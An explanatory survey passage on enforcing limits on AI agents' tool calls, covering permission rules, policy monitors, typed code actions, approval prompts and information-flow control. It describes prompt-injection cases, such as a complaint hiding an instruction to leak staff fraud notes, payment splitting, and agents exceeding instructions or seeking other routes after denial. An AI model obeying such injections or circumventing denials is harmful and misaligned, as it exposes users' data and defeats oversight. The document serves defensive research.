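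A deny pattern that is too narrow lets through commands it was meant to block, whereas an allow pattern with the same fault only prompts the user unnecessarily. Allow patterns also tend to become too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed a whole language interpreter, such as Python's, which in practice is close to allowing everything.

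### Typed arguments and earlier calls

Predicates over typed arguments avoid much of this brittleness. JSON can express eight thousand as `8000` or `8e3`, but the parser turns both into the same number before the host compares it with the price. A call with one acceptable argument can still be unsafe, so Claude Code doesn't let allow rules test the value of an individual parameter, though deny and ask rules can.

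Some policies depend on what happened earlier. For example, an agent should identify a customer before opening that customer's order. Kamath and colleagues express this as a rule over the trace, a record of the calls so far, their results and the tools' state. The agent may open an order only if an earlier lookup by email succeeded and returned the order's owner. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, tests whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with the new call added. If not, the system has the model generate a different call. The share of tasks completed within policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.

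*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records which messages and results could have influenced each call and evaluates rules written in Datalog, a database query language. A rule can require, for instance, an approval in the call's history. Across three models on customer-service tasks, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for an airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for a shop. The median decision took less than a millisecond.

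FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. A call's history may also be too narrow for the refund rule. Two separate conversations about A-17 might not influence each other, in which case neither history would contain the other's refund. The count still has to come from the order database.

Limits on individual payments have a similar gap. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when the policy limited the total over a period.

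### Labelling tools and finding the hazards

So far, the developer has known which rules to write. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to find them. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, disclosing the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the agent has permission to use both tools.

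The method adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering technique used in aviation that looks for hazards in the interactions between components. For the calendar agent, it has five steps:

1. List the people affected, such as the user and the other attendees.
2. List what each of them values and the corresponding loss. The user values privacy and could lose it through a leak.
3. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as private details in an email.
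4. Decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. Notification emails may contain only essential details unless the user authorises more.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that a program can check. Event details are private to anyone who isn't attending, information derived from them is at least as private, and no `send_email` call may contain data private to its recipient.

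Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers, for actions to block, require, allow without asking or refer to the user. Required actions are harder to enforce than the others. For example, one rule requires an email to every attendee after a meeting moves. A monitor that can only refuse calls can block all others until the agent sends the emails, but it can't make the agent send them.

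A host needs a description of what each tool does to apply general rules to many tools. Doshi and colleagues would require MCP servers to supply at least three labels, covering the tool's capabilities (such as reading, writing or executing), the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trusted. The host could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes externally, and prompt the user when a label is "unsure". It would also have to track the labels as the model combines data, which is the task of information-flow control.

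Doshi and colleagues tested the calendar design in Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for counterexamples. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. The search covered all sequences only up to a fixed length, and the result depends on the labels being correct. They had not yet built an engine to intercept real calls.

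Some products already use the simpler annotations that MCP provides. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page, Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only. Docker's runtime classifies a tool with a read-only annotation as safe, which is reasonable only if the annotation comes from a trusted server.

### Checking the tool's code

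A program can also derive a tool's description from its code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype, built at Brown University, that does this. In the paper's example, a tool called `write_file` writes files and also sends the size of each file to a metrics service, but its description covers only the writing.

Their prototype uses static analysis, which examines every way the code could execute without running it, to produce a synopsis of the tool's possible effects. The synopsis for `write_file` lists both a file write and a network write. The host compares these effects with the policy before each call.

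The analysis alone rejects calls that the user would allow. A user might allow writing only inside the project folder, but each call supplies its own path after the analysis has finished. Since `write_file` could write anywhere, the host has to refuse every call to it, including those that would have stayed in the folder.

Adam and colleagues have the tool's developer put a small sandbox around each effect. The host sends settings with every call, and the sandbox checks the actual path just before the write. The developer might forget a sandbox or set one up wrongly, so a second analysis confirms that every effect goes through one and that the tool's code can't change the settings.

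The comparison covered three coding scenarios, each with one version that had only intended effects and one that had an unwanted effect. A single sandbox around the whole tool server stopped the unwanted effect in only one scenario, where it also blocked legitimate work. Static analysis alone stopped all three unwanted effects but rejected legitimate work in one scenario. The combined design handled all six cases correctly. These cases, replayed from recorded sessions, show that the approach is feasible but give little evidence of how often it would reject useful calls in practice.

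The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections for Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably. The analysis can't follow effects into shell commands, databases or web services. The sandbox distinguishes websites only by domain, so it can't allow reading a social media post while forbidding writing one. The prototype also assumes an "oracle" that supplies the right policy for each prompt.

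A correct refusal can also cause trouble if it comes late, because the agent may have already changed several files and the work is left half done. Adam and colleagues suggest grouping the calls from one prompt into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all. That seems practical for files in a temporary folder, which the host can discard, but discarding files can't undo a payment.

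### Asking the user

The refund predicate can't determine whether the jumper arrived in the wrong colour. A person who reads the complaint and looks at a photograph might be able to, so it makes sense to ask a person for approval when a decision needs facts or judgement that the rules lack. Approval protects less when requests are frequent, because people stop reading them.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Stronger evidence of carelessness comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate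 fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. But two other papers also found problems with relying on user approval. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files.

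Better approval prompts help somewhat. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient and tool are both permitted, so a conventional prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

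| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the most effective prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

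The shop should therefore require approval in addition to the predicate, not as a way to override it. The host evaluates the predicate first, so nobody has to review the $8,000 request. If the predicate holds, an employee judges the complaint. The host then evaluates the predicate again before paying, because another refund may have gone through in the meantime.

Runtimes can also reduce the number of permission prompts. Automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Options, Not Clicks* keeps the "Always Allow" button but limits each permission to a boundary, such as a folder.

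The classifier that Anthropic now uses by default blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and its performance didn't decline over a session. But it is a language model, so it can't guarantee that a dangerous command will be blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

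A user's refusal has limited effect too. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had asked. Agents also look for another way to reach the same goal after a denial, which can be useful if the user objected to a particular command but unwelcome if they objected to its purpose.

### What the rules cost to write and maintain

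None of these works measures how many hours their rules take to write, so a comparison has to rest on what each approach requires.

| Kind of rule | Initial work | When it needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | One entry per tool | A tool appears, or an existing one gains new functions |
| Command pattern | A pattern for each form of a command, with test examples | Commands or options change, or users tire of prompts |
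| Predicate over arguments | A condition, plus access to current records | The policy or the database changes |
| Rule over a sequence | A condition on earlier events, plus reliable recording of them | A new tool offers another route to the same effect |
| Rule over labels | Hazard analysis, general rules and labels for every tool | A tool changes but its label doesn't |
| Code analysis with sandboxes | Changes to each tool's code and a policy for each call | The code or the libraries it uses change |

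A rule that is easy to write can take a lot of effort to use. A short list that requires approval for every shell command takes minutes to set up, but the user then has to make the same decision many times a day. The refund predicate takes more programming at the start but needs little attention while the shop's policy stays the same.

Language models can reduce the work of writing rules by translating a policy from English into Datalog. The airline and shop policies in Palumbo and colleagues' test run to hundreds of lines of English. A model may omit a condition or invent one, so Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Much of the work then shifts from writing rules to reviewing them, and the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that has no rule, however reliably it enforces the others.

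Strict rules can also prevent agents from completing their tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, adding one of FORGE's policies to a prompt-based defence cut the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

The shop can manage with the refund predicate, a list of its three tools, and an employee's approval for disputed complaints. These rules do little to constrain the tool that runs code, because its only argument is a program.

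## Can a type checker limit what model-written code does?

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to total 200 invoices. With ordinary tool calls, the model has to fetch and read the invoices one at a time, and the text of all 200 ends up in the conversation. If the shop offers its tools as functions in a programming language, the model can write one short program that loops over the invoices and returns the sum.

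Researchers call such a program a code action. *Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which code actions did better than separate tool calls on task performance, speed and token use. Most systems have the model write Python or Bash (the language of the Linux command line), because both are so common that models write them well.

### What ordinary Python gives away

The host can still apply the refund predicate to a code action if the program's `issue_refund` function sends every request through the host. But Python's standard library can also open files, contact other machines and start other programs without going through `issue_refund`. *Safe Scala*, an introduction from the software company VirtusLab, calls unrestricted code generation "inherently insecure" for this reason.

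Mell and colleagues trace the problem to code that mixes two kinds of computation. Internal computation, such as loops, comparisons and addition, changes nothing outside the program. External calls send emails or query databases or other models. Python doesn't separate the two, so a host can't easily pick out the parts that need control.

A fixed list of tools restores control over an agent but stops it from processing data in code. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only references that come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. With a Python interpreter, the agent can ignore the database and write an invented reference to the file. A single tool that fetches a record and writes it in one step would prevent that, but the agent then couldn't sort or filter records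 in code. The model would have to read them one by one to find the earliest paper.

Several research systems try to keep both control and flexibility by having the model write in a restricted, typed language. The host sends the program to a type checker, runs it only if it passes, and otherwise returns the error so that the model can try again. Because type checking is static, a single check covers every input and branch. It also rejects a program with a type error before any of it runs, whereas a Python program that crashes halfway may already have sent emails.

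### Capabilities that appear in types

Odersky and colleagues call their system TACIT, for "Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types". It builds on an old idea, object capabilities, in which permissions are ordinary objects in the program that code cannot forge. To write to a file, code must hold the object that represents the file, and it can get that object only from code that already has it.

In a long program, it is hard to track which code holds a capability, because a function can hold one without its ordinary type showing it. Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, that makes the compiler track this. It adds a capture set to each type, listing the capabilities that a value of that type might use. If `f` is a file, the function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, which means that it takes a string, returns no useful value (`Unit`) and may use `f`.

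A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set. It is pure, which means that it holds no capabilities and therefore can't write to a file or send a message. The thicker arrow in `String => Unit` marks a function that may use any capability. A function with a smaller capture set can stand in for one with a larger set, but not the other way round:

`String -> Unit  <:  String ->{f} Unit  <:  String => Unit`

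The compiler infers these sets and tracks them through the program. If a logger writes to `f`, the logger captures `f`, and any function that uses the logger captures the logger.

For the invoices, the shop's host could require a function of type `List[Double] -> Double`, which takes a list of numbers and returns a number. The compiler would accept `xs => xs.sum`. If the model added a line that issued a refund through a capability named `refunds`, the function's type would become `List[Double] ->{refunds} Double`, and the compiler would reject it.

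The compiler would reject the function even if the refund were in a branch that never ran, because a capture set covers everything the function could use. But it would accept a function that added the numbers wrongly or looped forever, since neither fault requires a capability.

### File access that ends with its block

TACIT's library hands out capabilities for limited stretches of code. To read an invoice, the model might write the following, which is slightly simplified:

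```scala
val total = requestFileSystem("/invoices") { fs =>
  val text = fs.access("A-17.txt").read()
  addLines(text)
}
```

The library creates `fs`, a capability for the folder `/invoices`, and passes it to the block of code in braces. When the block finishes, the capability expires. The block may return the total, which is only a number. But the model could also try to take the access itself out of the block:

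```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("A-17.txt").read()
}
```

This block returns a function that would read the file when called later. Its type, `() ->{fs} String`, mentions `fs`. Because `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, a valid type for `later` can't mention it, so the compiler rejects the program. The same reasoning applies if the model puts the capability in a list or assigns it to an outside variable.

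Odersky and colleagues show such errors from their benchmark runs. In one, the agent tried to return a list of file handles from the block. In another, it declared a function's parameter as a plain file entry with an empty capture set, and the compiler rejected a call that passed it a real file entry. Both look like ordinary programming habits that are unsafe here.

The library, rather than the type checker, checks that a path lies inside the folder, because the program may only compute the path while it runs. If the path leads elsewhere, the library raises an error. Network access and external commands work the same way. The program requests a capability for a list of hosts or command names, the compiler confines the capability to its block, and the library checks each actual request against the list. In a multi-turn conversation, variables persist from one snippet to the next, but a capability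 granted in one turn expires before the next.

### Closing the loopholes in Scala

Some Scala features would defeat these checks. A type cast, for example, tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. An agent could use one to relabel a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` as `String -> Unit`, and the type would no longer show that the function can use the file. Human programmers sometimes need such features, but *Safe Mode*, a page of Scala's official reference, says that agent-generated code shouldn't have access to them.

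Safe mode imposes six restrictions on a program:

- It can't use unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
- It can't use the library module that holds the unsafe operations on capabilities.
- It can't use annotations that switch off checks.
- It can't use reflection, which lets a program inspect and call its own parts by name while it runs.
- It must compile with capture checking on, including for changes to stored data.
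- It can use a global object only if that object is itself safe.

The last restriction matters because a library function that looks harmless might write to a file internally. A library satisfies the restriction if it is also compiled in safe mode, or if a programmer reviews it and marks it `@assumeSafe`. Scala's example is a mailer that asks the user for confirmation before every email. The mailer uses an unsafe module, but agent code can reach that module only through the confirmation step. An agent can't put the annotation on its own code, but if a programmer marks an unsafe library by mistake, the compiler won't report the resulting gap in protection.

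The restriction on libraries also applies only to global objects. A developer can pass a capability from any module, safe or unsafe, to the agent's code as an argument. If the shop passed an object with a method for changing prices, the agent could change prices and the program would still type-check.

Safe mode doesn't control exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program when, for example, it divides by zero or runs out of memory. They can happen almost anywhere, so tracking them in types would be too cumbersome. Instead, the host wraps the agent's code in a construct that turns any exception into an ordinary value.

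All of this is new, and capture checking still requires an experimental setting, according to Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*. When VirtusLab described safe mode in spring 2026, only the compiler's nightly builds included it. Odersky and colleagues say that the underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but that safe mode as a whole still needs one. Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* announces CapybaraClaw, an agent built on TACIT and intended for production use.

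### Effect types and hidden constructors

Zhou and colleagues built a system called ELBA in Haskell, a language that has separated pure computation from effects for decades. A computation that has an effect, such as reading a file or contacting a server, has a type marked `IO`, for input and output. Any program that includes such a computation also has a type marked `IO`.

A host can therefore restrict an agent by stating the type of answer it wants. For example, it can require a calculator to return an `Int`, a whole number. A user might tell the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. If the model writes a program that does this, the program has an `IO` type instead of `Int`, and the type checker rejects it. The host needs no rule about deletion, because the type `Int` rules out all effects. Haskell has ways to bypass this restriction, but ELBA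 can exclude them by using an established safe subset of the language.

Most agents need some effects. For the bibliography agent, the developer defines a new effect type called `BibIO` and gives it three operations, shown here in simplified form:

```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first finds the identifiers (DOIs) of matching papers, the second fetches a paper's record, and the third adds a record to the file. The host requests a program of type `BibIO ()` from the agent, where the empty brackets mean it returns no value. Haskell's general function for writing files has type `IO`, so it can't appear in that program.

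Even with restricted effects, the agent might pass an invented record to `appendToBibFile`. To prevent this, the developer hides the constructor of `Trusted`, the function that wraps a value in that type. Agent code can hold and read a `Trusted Bib`, but only the library can create one, and only for records from DBLP. Within these limits, the agent can sort, filter and loop freely.

Zhou and colleagues tested the design on 100 computer science topics, using Claude Sonnet 5. They counted a citation as hallucinated if its authors, year or DOI were wrong. ELBA produced 925 citations, none of them hallucinated. A conventional agent with a web search tool produced 1,002, of which 19 were hallucinated, and used about four times as many model calls and 65 times as many input tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the types, because the conventional agent composed its citations from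 search results and memory while ELBA copied records from a database. A fixed tool that fetched and wrote the records would presumably have been as accurate. The types also can't ensure that a genuine paper is relevant to the topic.

In ELBA, a program names a file with a value of type `Path`, whose constructor is hidden, so passing an ordinary string, such as the address of a password file, fails the type check. The host supplies one `Path` for a root folder, and the program can narrow it with the `//` operator, as in `root // "A-17.txt"`. At run time, the operator follows any links in the file system and refuses a result outside the original folder. As in TACIT, the compiler ensures that all file access goes through the library, which checks where each path leads.

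### Sub-agents under the same limits

A program written in one go can't respond to what it finds, so ELBA lets the agent write programs that call the agent again. The library's `agent` function takes a set of permitted definitions and a prompt, and returns a value of whatever type the surrounding program needs. When a program calls this function, ELBA prompts the model for code, type-checks the code against that type and runs it. The bibliography agent might search for a topic, fetch the first record and pass it to a sub-agent, which decides whether to refine the search or write to the file.

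The call to the sub-agent sits inside a `BibIO` program, so Haskell infers that the sub-agent's code must have type `BibIO ()`. The parent can give a sub-agent less power, for example by requiring a plain number or passing it a `Path` to a single subfolder. The parent can't give it more power, because a program of type `IO ()` can't be used inside one of type `BibIO ()`.

Zhou and colleagues state ELBA's guarantee in general form. If a language enforces some property for every well-typed program, and all agent-generated code must type-check before it runs, then the property also holds for the whole application, agents included. Their proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to program text:

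1. Take an application that calls `agent`, and replace each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the reply and evaluates it if it passes.
2. The new application produces the same effects as the old one, and it is now an ordinary well-typed program, so the language's existing guarantee covers it.
3. The model's reply may call `agent` again, so the proof proceeds by induction on the permitted depth of sub-agents. At depth 0 a call returns nothing. At depth n + 1, the replacement uses only functions already built for depths up to n.

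This argument doesn't depend on what the model writes, so the guarantee holds even if the model is adversarial. The guarantee covers only the properties that the language and its libraries already enforce, and faults in either can break it.

In practice, it is easy to break the condition that all agent code must pass the checker. Zhou and colleagues meet it by requiring the whole application, including the code that retries failed attempts, to be written in the same language. TACIT is instead an MCP server that runs Scala snippets, so developers can connect an existing agent such as Claude Code without changing it. But if that agent keeps its own shell tool, the compiler doesn't check the commands it runs there. VirtusLab therefore suggests making the Scala server the agent's only MCP server and offering every other tool as a library function inside it.

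### Can models write code like this?

Models' training data contains little Scala with capture checking, so such code might have been too hard for them to write. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark where an agent handles simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop. They compared ordinary tool calling with typed Scala programs and averaged the share of solved tasks over ten runs.

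| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Shop, tool calls | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the typed results, which are easier to work with than raw JSON, and to the compiler's error messages. The smallest gains may be noise, but nothing suggests that the typed language made the agents worse. The three models tested are open-weight and weaker than today's best models, so stronger models should do at least as well.

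On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from GitHub, MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7 per cent through TACIT and 43.3 per cent with its usual tools, a difference of five issues. A likely reason is that coding work relies on shell commands, which are more awkward to express through the library.

The compiler caused few retries and little delay. Depending on the model and domain, 0.32 to 7.93 per cent of the snippets on τ²-bench needed a retry, and those snippets averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Compilation took less than a second once the system had warmed up. The recurring errors had little to do with safety. Agents failed to handle values that might be missing, or wrote a price such as $50 in a kind of string where Scala treats the dollar sign as the start of a variable name. ELBA uses another language and newer models, but its figures are similar. On tasks from AgentDojo, Zhou and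 colleagues counted 0.13 retries per run, and 7 of 2,688 runs exceeded the retry limit.

These results show that models can write the code, but they don't show whether types can enforce a company's policy. In the airline tasks, the function that cancels a reservation accepted any reservation number, and the rules about who may cancel what were in the agent's instructions. Even the best combination in the table failed on more than a fifth of the tasks, although every program that ran had passed the type checker.

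Someone also has to write the typed library. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the function declarations for each τ²-bench domain add a few hundred more, roughly as many as the JSON schemas they replace. Only the reusable part requires a programmer who understands capture checking.

### Gathering the external calls

Quasar requires less of the model and checks less in advance. Mell and colleagues found that models struggled to write its unfamiliar notation, so they had the models write Python and used a program to translate it into Quasar. The translator accepts function calls, local variables, conditions and `for` loops, but rejects features such as classes. Restricting GPT-5 to this subset of Python lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 71.8 to 71.4 per cent on questions about images and from 64.5 to 63.4 per cent on AgentDojo. When the model could try again after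 seeing the translator's error messages, accuracy rose to 72.3 and 67.7 per cent respectively.

In the translated program, every effect is an external call, and the developer can annotate each external function with the effects that matter, such as the resources it uses. Everything else is internal code, which Quasar can run freely and in any order without changing the result. One use for this is to reduce interruptions. Suppose a program looks up three customers and emails each of them. An agent that asks permission for every email stops three times. Quasar works in rounds:

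1. It runs all the internal code it can.
2. It collects every external call whose arguments are now known.
3. It asks the user to approve the whole batch, and ends the program if the user refuses.
4. It makes the calls and returns to the first step with their results.

The three emails would appear in one request. A call that depends on another call's result must wait for the next round, so the savings vary. On both the image questions and AgentDojo, users had to respond 26 per cent less often on average. On 80 research tasks with about 100 documents each, they had to respond 97 per cent less often.

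Mell and colleagues counted interruptions but did not measure how well people reviewed the batches. A user who skims single prompts might skim a list of a hundred calls even faster, although seeing related calls together could make a suspicious one easier to notice. Two refunds for A-17 could be in the same batch, so the shop would still need its atomic refund check.

### Plans that carry a proof

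In *Guardians of the Agents*, the programming-language researcher Erik Meijer proposes that an agent should "generate, verify, then execute". Before any tool runs, the model writes a complete plan in a restricted format, referring to future results by name, and a program checks the plan against formal rules.

One of his examples shows how carefully people must write those rules. A user asks the agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model returns a shorter plan that deletes every text file in the folder. If the rule requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, the plan satisfies it. The rule also needs a frame condition, which specifies what must stay the same. If F is the set of files before the plan runs and F′ the set afterwards, the full rule is F′ = F \ {foo.txt, bar.txt}, and the shorter plan violates it whenever the folder contains a third text file.

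In a 2026 talk, Meijer went further and asked the model to supply a proof along with the plan. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of the talk, gives a small example in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or delete a file and continue. Two rules define when a plan contains no deletion:

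- A plan that finishes with an answer contains no deletion.
- A plan that reads a file contains no deletion if, for every possible content of the file, the rest of the plan contains none.

No rule covers a plan that deletes a file, so nobody can prove such a plan safe. A plan to read a file and report its length can be proved safe in two steps. The second rule requires the proof to hold whatever the file contains, including a hidden instruction. The host then needs to trust only the checker, the rules and the interpreter that carries out the plan, because how the model found the proof doesn't matter. Computer scientists developed this technique, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s.

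The proof establishes only what the rules define, not that the agent should have read that file or that the answer keeps its contents confidential. It would be worthless if the interpreter deleted files while reading them. Proofs can in principle express much richer properties than capture sets can, but somebody has to formalise each property first. In another talk, Meijer suggests having solvers check plans automatically against a company's business rules. The model would then not have to write a proof, but the company would still have to formalise its rules.

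Meijer's article reports no experiments, and he says nobody has formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues object to designs that fix the whole program before the agent has read any data, because many tasks require decisions that depend on the data. The shop's agent, for example, has to read a complaint before deciding how to handle it. A plan could branch on the complaint's contents, but only for cases the model had included in advance.

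### What is left until the program runs

| System | Checked before the program runs | Left to run time |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Which capabilities each piece of code can use, and that none outlives its block | Paths, network hosts, command names and exceptions |
| ELBA | Which effects the program can have, and that protected values come from the library | Where a path leads |
| Quasar | That the program fits the permitted subset of Python | The user's approval of each batch of external calls |
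| Meijer's proposal | That the plan satisfies the formal rules | Conditions that depend on facts not yet known |

The refund rule falls mostly in the last column, because it depends on the shop's current records. The type checker can guarantee that the program reaches the payment service only through `issue_refund`, whereas an ordinary Python program could reach it in other ways. The host's predicate then allows or rejects each refund, as it did for single calls.

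External commands are the largest gap. When a Scala program starts another program, the compiler checks the request to start it but not the other program's code. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as strong as the list of permitted commands. They recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. TACIT also has a stricter setting that blocks file-handling commands, since these would bypass the library's own file functions. But an example in the library's documentation requests permission to run `python`, and a program with that permission can use all of Python's standard library.

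ELBA's file library provides no way to run external commands, and an agent that only adds up invoices or handles customer requests may never need one. Coding agents run external commands constantly, for example to build a project or run its tests, and the build and test tools execute project code that the Scala compiler hasn't checked.

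## Can language rules keep secrets and hostile instructions away from tools?

Suppose the shop gives its agent a fourth tool, `send_message(recipient, text)`, for answering customers. The agent can also read the staff's notes on suspected fraud. The customer who placed order A-17 sends a complaint with a hidden instruction to copy those notes into the reply. The agent reads the notes and sends them to the customer. The shop allows the agent to read notes and message customers, so checking each call separately gives no reason to block either one. A type checker that only limits which functions a program can use would also accept a program that calls both.

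Odersky and colleagues see this as a weakness of both permission rules and approval prompts, since an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and disclose it in another. The shop needs to control whether information from the notes can reach the message. Information-flow control is meant to do this, using rules that follow data through a program and limit where it, or anything derived from it, may go.

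### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) attaches a two-part label to every piece of data. The integrity part records whether the data is trusted or could have been written by an outsider. The confidentiality part records who may read it. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, but a label can also list the permitted readers.

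When a program derives something from two pieces of data, the result's label combines the restrictions on both. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

The labels form a lattice, in which ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. The join ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from x and y gets the label ℓₓ ⊔ ℓᵧ. Each tool's policy sets the most restrictive label the tool accepts, and the host runs a call only if the call's label is at or below that limit.

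A host can't tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output. In the basic design, it therefore gives the output the joined label of the whole conversation. Suppose the shop accepts refund calls only from a trusted conversation, and lets a message go out only if the recipient may read everything in the conversation. The agent then loses permissions as it reads:

| What the agent has just read | Label of the conversation | Refund? | Message to the customer? |
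|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's request about A-17 | Trusted, anyone may read | Yes | Yes |
| The order record | Trusted, staff and customer may read | Yes | Yes |
| A courier's web page | Untrusted, staff and customer may read | No | Yes |
| The staff's fraud notes | Untrusted, staff may read | No | No |

The host lowers the conversation's integrity because of where the courier's page came from, even if the page is harmless. This decision doesn't depend on the page's text, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording an injection. The protection does depend on correct labels. If the shop marked the courier's site as trusted, the refund tool would stay available.

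The two rules also protect against different things. If the shop enforced only the rule about readers, a hostile web page could still make the agent send the customer a misleading message, but not one that uses the fraud notes.

Complaints are untrusted too, so under these rules the agent could never pay a refund after reading one. Most of the designs that follow are meant to keep untrusted text out of the conversation in which the agent issues tool calls.

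### A privileged model and a quarantined one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model has tools and takes instructions from the user. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If an employee asks for a summary of the latest complaint, the system works like this:

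1. The privileged model asks for the complaint. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1` and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the employee sees the summary.

The privileged model receives neither the complaint nor the summary, so an instruction hidden in either can't reach it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only picks a category from a fixed list. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

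Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the employee to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind later found. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and if an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address. The attacker can then steal the document by changing only an argument, without changing which tools run.

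### CaMeL: plan first, then track the data

In DeepMind's CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before seeing any outside data. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at every tool call. CaMeL's "capabilities" are these labels on data, not the unforgeable permissions that TACIT uses.

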